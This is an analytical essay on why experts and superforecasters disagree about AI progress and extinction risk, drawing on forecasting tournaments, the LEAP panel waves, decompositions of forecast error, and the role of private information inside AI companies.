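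Lahiri and Sheng (2008), in *Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model*, split the non-informational part into differences in forecasters' initial priors, in the weight they put on those priors, and in how they interpret public news. Initial priors accounted for nearly all of the disagreement 24 months ahead but only about 30% near the end of the forecast period, when most of it came from the other two sources. *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates*, a later study of a new survey, also found that disagreement persists to a puzzling degree as uncertainty resolves. It attributes this to different priors, to forecasters who don't update every time, and to different models for interpreting public information.

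This method could lead to the wrong conclusion if applied directly to AI. It relies on growth and inflation returning to an average, whereas the time horizon of AI systems compounds, so early differences between forecasts grow whatever their source. If one forecaster has inside evidence that the horizon doubles every 4 months and another, seeing only public data, thinks it doubles every 7 months, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.25 three months ahead and by a factor of 6 two years ahead. Private information causes this widening gap, which in the economists' data is a sign of different priors.

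Even so, AI forecasts show a version of this pattern. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years. Compounding might explain such a gap in forecasts of capability, but it doesn't easily explain a gap in forecasts of extinction between people who nearly agree about capability. The economists' gap closed each year as the forecast period reached its last month, which for a 2100 forecast is seven decades away.

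### Bias, information and noise

Another method starts from forecasters' past accuracy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, split forecasting error into three components. They illustrate these with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

- Someone who sees the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. The average is 25%, which is correct, and all the variation comes from information.
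- Someone who sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0% or 60%. The average is 30%, and the extra 5 points are bias.
- Someone who hears two results, one of them from an unrelated coin, and takes both as real says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The average is still 25%, but the variance is 0.1875, of which only 0.0625 follows the true outcome. The remaining 0.125 is noise.

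In the general model, Z* stands for the sum of all the signals relevant to an event, which happens if Z* is above zero, and Z is a forecaster's reading of those signals. Then

bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]

information = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*).

Bias, information and noise interact, so Satopää and colleagues use Shapley values to estimate how much each contributes to the difference in accuracy between two groups. They applied the method to forecasts from a tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Training people in probability, letting them work in teams and grouping the best performers together each improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to reduce bias.

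New evidence doesn't remove disagreement caused by noise. Two people with the same facts and no bias will still differ if each adds random error, and the remedy is to average their forecasts or train the forecasters. But noise is defined by how forecasts vary with outcomes, so nobody can identify it without knowing what happened, and identifying it from a single event is arguably impossible. Satopää and colleagues had between 87 and 191 resolved questions for each comparison.

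The method also requires questions that are nearly unrelated. The original questions ranged from bond yields to Ebola, and the correlation between forecasts on any two averaged 0.12. Questions about AI benchmarks all depend on how fast AI is improving, so a dozen of them may carry little more information than two or three. No questions about catastrophe have resolved. Once enough near-term questions have resolved, the method could show which camp's forecasts on them were noisier or more biased.

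### Four months of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument would bring forecasters' views closer together. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters, some superforecasters and others specialists in AI, biological threats, nuclear war and other risks, went through four stages of discussion in four months. The organisers wanted to reward good thinking about 2100 without waiting until then to find out who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly, and proposed also scoring people on how well they predict each other's judgments. The tournament therefore paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate forecasts of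 what other participants would say.

| Chance by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The all-cause figures are medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI figures come from 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, and the 3% is the AI specialists' estimate. Anyone who had given the other side's estimate as much weight as their own, using the geometric mean of the odds, would have ended near 1% for extinction caused by AI. Few people moved even part of the way toward that figure, and this was also true among the most active participants. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes this as a failure of the plan to get the two groups to converge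 on good predictions.

Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians weighing weak evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when nobody could prove them wrong. The extreme long-run forecasts and the overestimate of other people's concern fit this explanation. They would also fit a simpler one, in which some people tend to worry and assume that others do too.

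Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Facts about AI would not directly make anyone more afraid of nuclear war, so part of the disagreement about AI probably comes from people's general outlook rather than their specialist knowledge. Outlook can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

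Participants who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower risk estimates. This does not necessarily support the sceptics, because a person with typical views can predict others' forecasts well by reporting their own. If most participants leaned towards low estimates, the best predictors would tend to give low estimates whether or not those were right.

The format may have limited what the tournament could show. In comments on the announcement, several participants gave reasons for not converging. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on an initial forecast and then waiting, often for more than a week, for replies. Others blamed hasty notes, team loyalty, or the difficulty of changing anyone's mind in a comment thread. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 fixed most of these problems,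 but its two camps still finished far apart.

### What the first answers showed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
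|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Together, the four results are probably closer in strength to one result that favours the experts' view of AI by a ratio between 2 and 4, because all four are signs of the same fast progress. Multiplying their ratios gives 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

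On the climate questions, both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts had expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which was right for AI and wrong for climate. In the terms of Satopää and colleagues, this looks more like a shared lean towards change than better information, though a handful of questions is too few to establish that.

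Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The educated public did far worse. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so much of each person's error was specific to that person and cancelled out.

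The institute had hoped to learn whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. This was a weak test because, according to the tournament report, the people most and least worried about AI had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes could hardly favour either group. The result therefore doesn't show that the two groups' long-run estimates are equally good, or that short-run accuracy will never help in choosing between them.

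The larger surprise about AI should also do little to change estimates of extinction risk. Both groups had already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. Someone who learns that AI is ahead of schedule should expect powerful AI sooner, which leaves more years for something to go wrong before 2100, but they had mostly assumed it would arrive by then anyway. If a sceptic's estimate is low because they expect society to cope, a model winning a gold medal gives them little reason to change it.

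The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts gave it 9%, so a yes would favour the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of nine to one.

### Nine months of news

LEAP tested this differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people the same question twice while AI was advancing quickly. In the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 using statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On this scale, credit cards are a 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

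| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

After nine months of news, the experts' and superforecasters' averages had both risen, and the gap between them had fallen by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups had moved away from the public, whose gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81, perhaps because the public follows AI less closely.

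The published averages moved, but that doesn't show that the spread of forecasts within either group narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Some of that 11% had presumably found reasons to expect less, even though most measures of AI improved over the nine months between forecasts, and others may simply have given a different answer on a different day. The one hint of narrowing is that the share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%, but two people can agree on the most likely level and still give very different chances to level 10.

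AI progress can narrow the spread of forecasts by ruling out the lowest ones. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert forecast that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The final answer for 2030 can't now be lower than that, so about half of the experts have to raise their forecasts. The result doesn't rule out any higher forecast, and a quarter of the superforecasters had already forecast 60% or more.

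Agreement reached this way isn't a sign of accuracy. In the spring 2026 wave, the median forecast for the longest time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate, was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Three days before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to both forecasts.

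Forecasting groups outside the panel have moved in the same direction. According to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026), the group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, the same autumn that the AI Futures Project moved to 2027. The dates are now close, but the two groups define the milestone somewhat differently, and they may still disagree about what happens after it.

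### What outsiders can't see

The economists who found no role for private information studied growth and inflation, for which governments publish most of the relevant information. AI companies, by contrast, test their models for months before releasing them, know how much their own engineers gain from AI, and see research results that they may never publish. Differences in evidence could therefore explain a gap between insiders and outsiders on AI, even though they did not explain the gap the economists studied.

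Aumann's theorem suggests that insiders who can't publish their evidence can publish their forecasts instead, and outsiders can treat those as a summary of it. But outsiders don't know how much evidence a forecast is based on, a difficulty that Aumann raised with his coin example. Suppose an outsider has seen one head and three tails in four tosses, and so gives the next toss a 1/3 chance of heads. An insider announces 2/3, but the outsider can't tell from that how many tosses the insider has seen.

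| What the insider saw | Insider's forecast | Outsider's forecast if told this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 toss, a head | 67% | 43% |
| 4 tosses, 3 heads | 67% | 50% |
| 10 tosses, 7 heads | 67% | 56% |

The same announcement should move the outsider's estimate by 10 points or by 23, depending on a number that only the insider knows. In theory, the two would still converge if they traded estimates enough times, but people who work at AI companies and people who doubt them seldom do. An insider could help by saying what kind of evidence the forecast rests on and how much of it there is, even without giving the results.

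Early access to models that follow the existing trend explains little of a difference of decades between forecasts. Suppose an insider sees each model six months before the public does, and the time horizon doubles every four months. The insider's newest model is then one and a half doublings ahead, a factor of 2.8. An outsider who trusts the trend already expects this, so seeing the model early would barely change their forecast date, while an outsider who ignores the trend is about six months behind. Private results matter far more if they show that the trend has broken, either because a new model is much better than the trend predicts or because a method that drove progress has stopped working.

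Information from inside the companies has already become public in 2026, but different disclosures supported different forecasts. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier because of METR's estimate for Anthropic, while Naam took OpenAI's and Google's own figures as evidence that such forecasts were much too fast. METR's estimate did help some people agree, namely those who already shared a model in which faster research leads to everything else.

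Disclosure could also backfire, for the reason Suen's model describes. A company chooses which results to release, and it gains from seeming both capable and safe. Forecasters who disagree about how much this distorts its reports would draw different conclusions from each new one, so more reports could push them further apart. An independent evaluator who fixed the tests in advance and published every result would reduce this risk, because forecasters could debate the results without also debating how they were selected.

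Sharing results from unreleased models would probably help most with disagreements about dates. It would also help with disagreements about risk where people differ only about pace. The two experts who put the chance of rapid progress at 10% and 50%, for example, therefore put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.8% and 6%. If both concluded from an unreleased model's results that rapid progress was 80% likely, both would estimate 8.4%. Sharing results would help much less with the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, whose estimates of the risk once dangerous systems are feasible differ by a factor of 42.

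Comparing insiders with outsiders can't settle how much private evidence matters, because people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join an AI company. A better test would give a random half of a panel confidential access to results from unreleased models, and collect forecasts from everyone before and after. If the forecasts of the half with access moved towards those of the insiders, private information would explain part of the gap. If that half stayed divided along the same lines as before, then lack of access to the insiders' evidence was not the cause of the disagreement.
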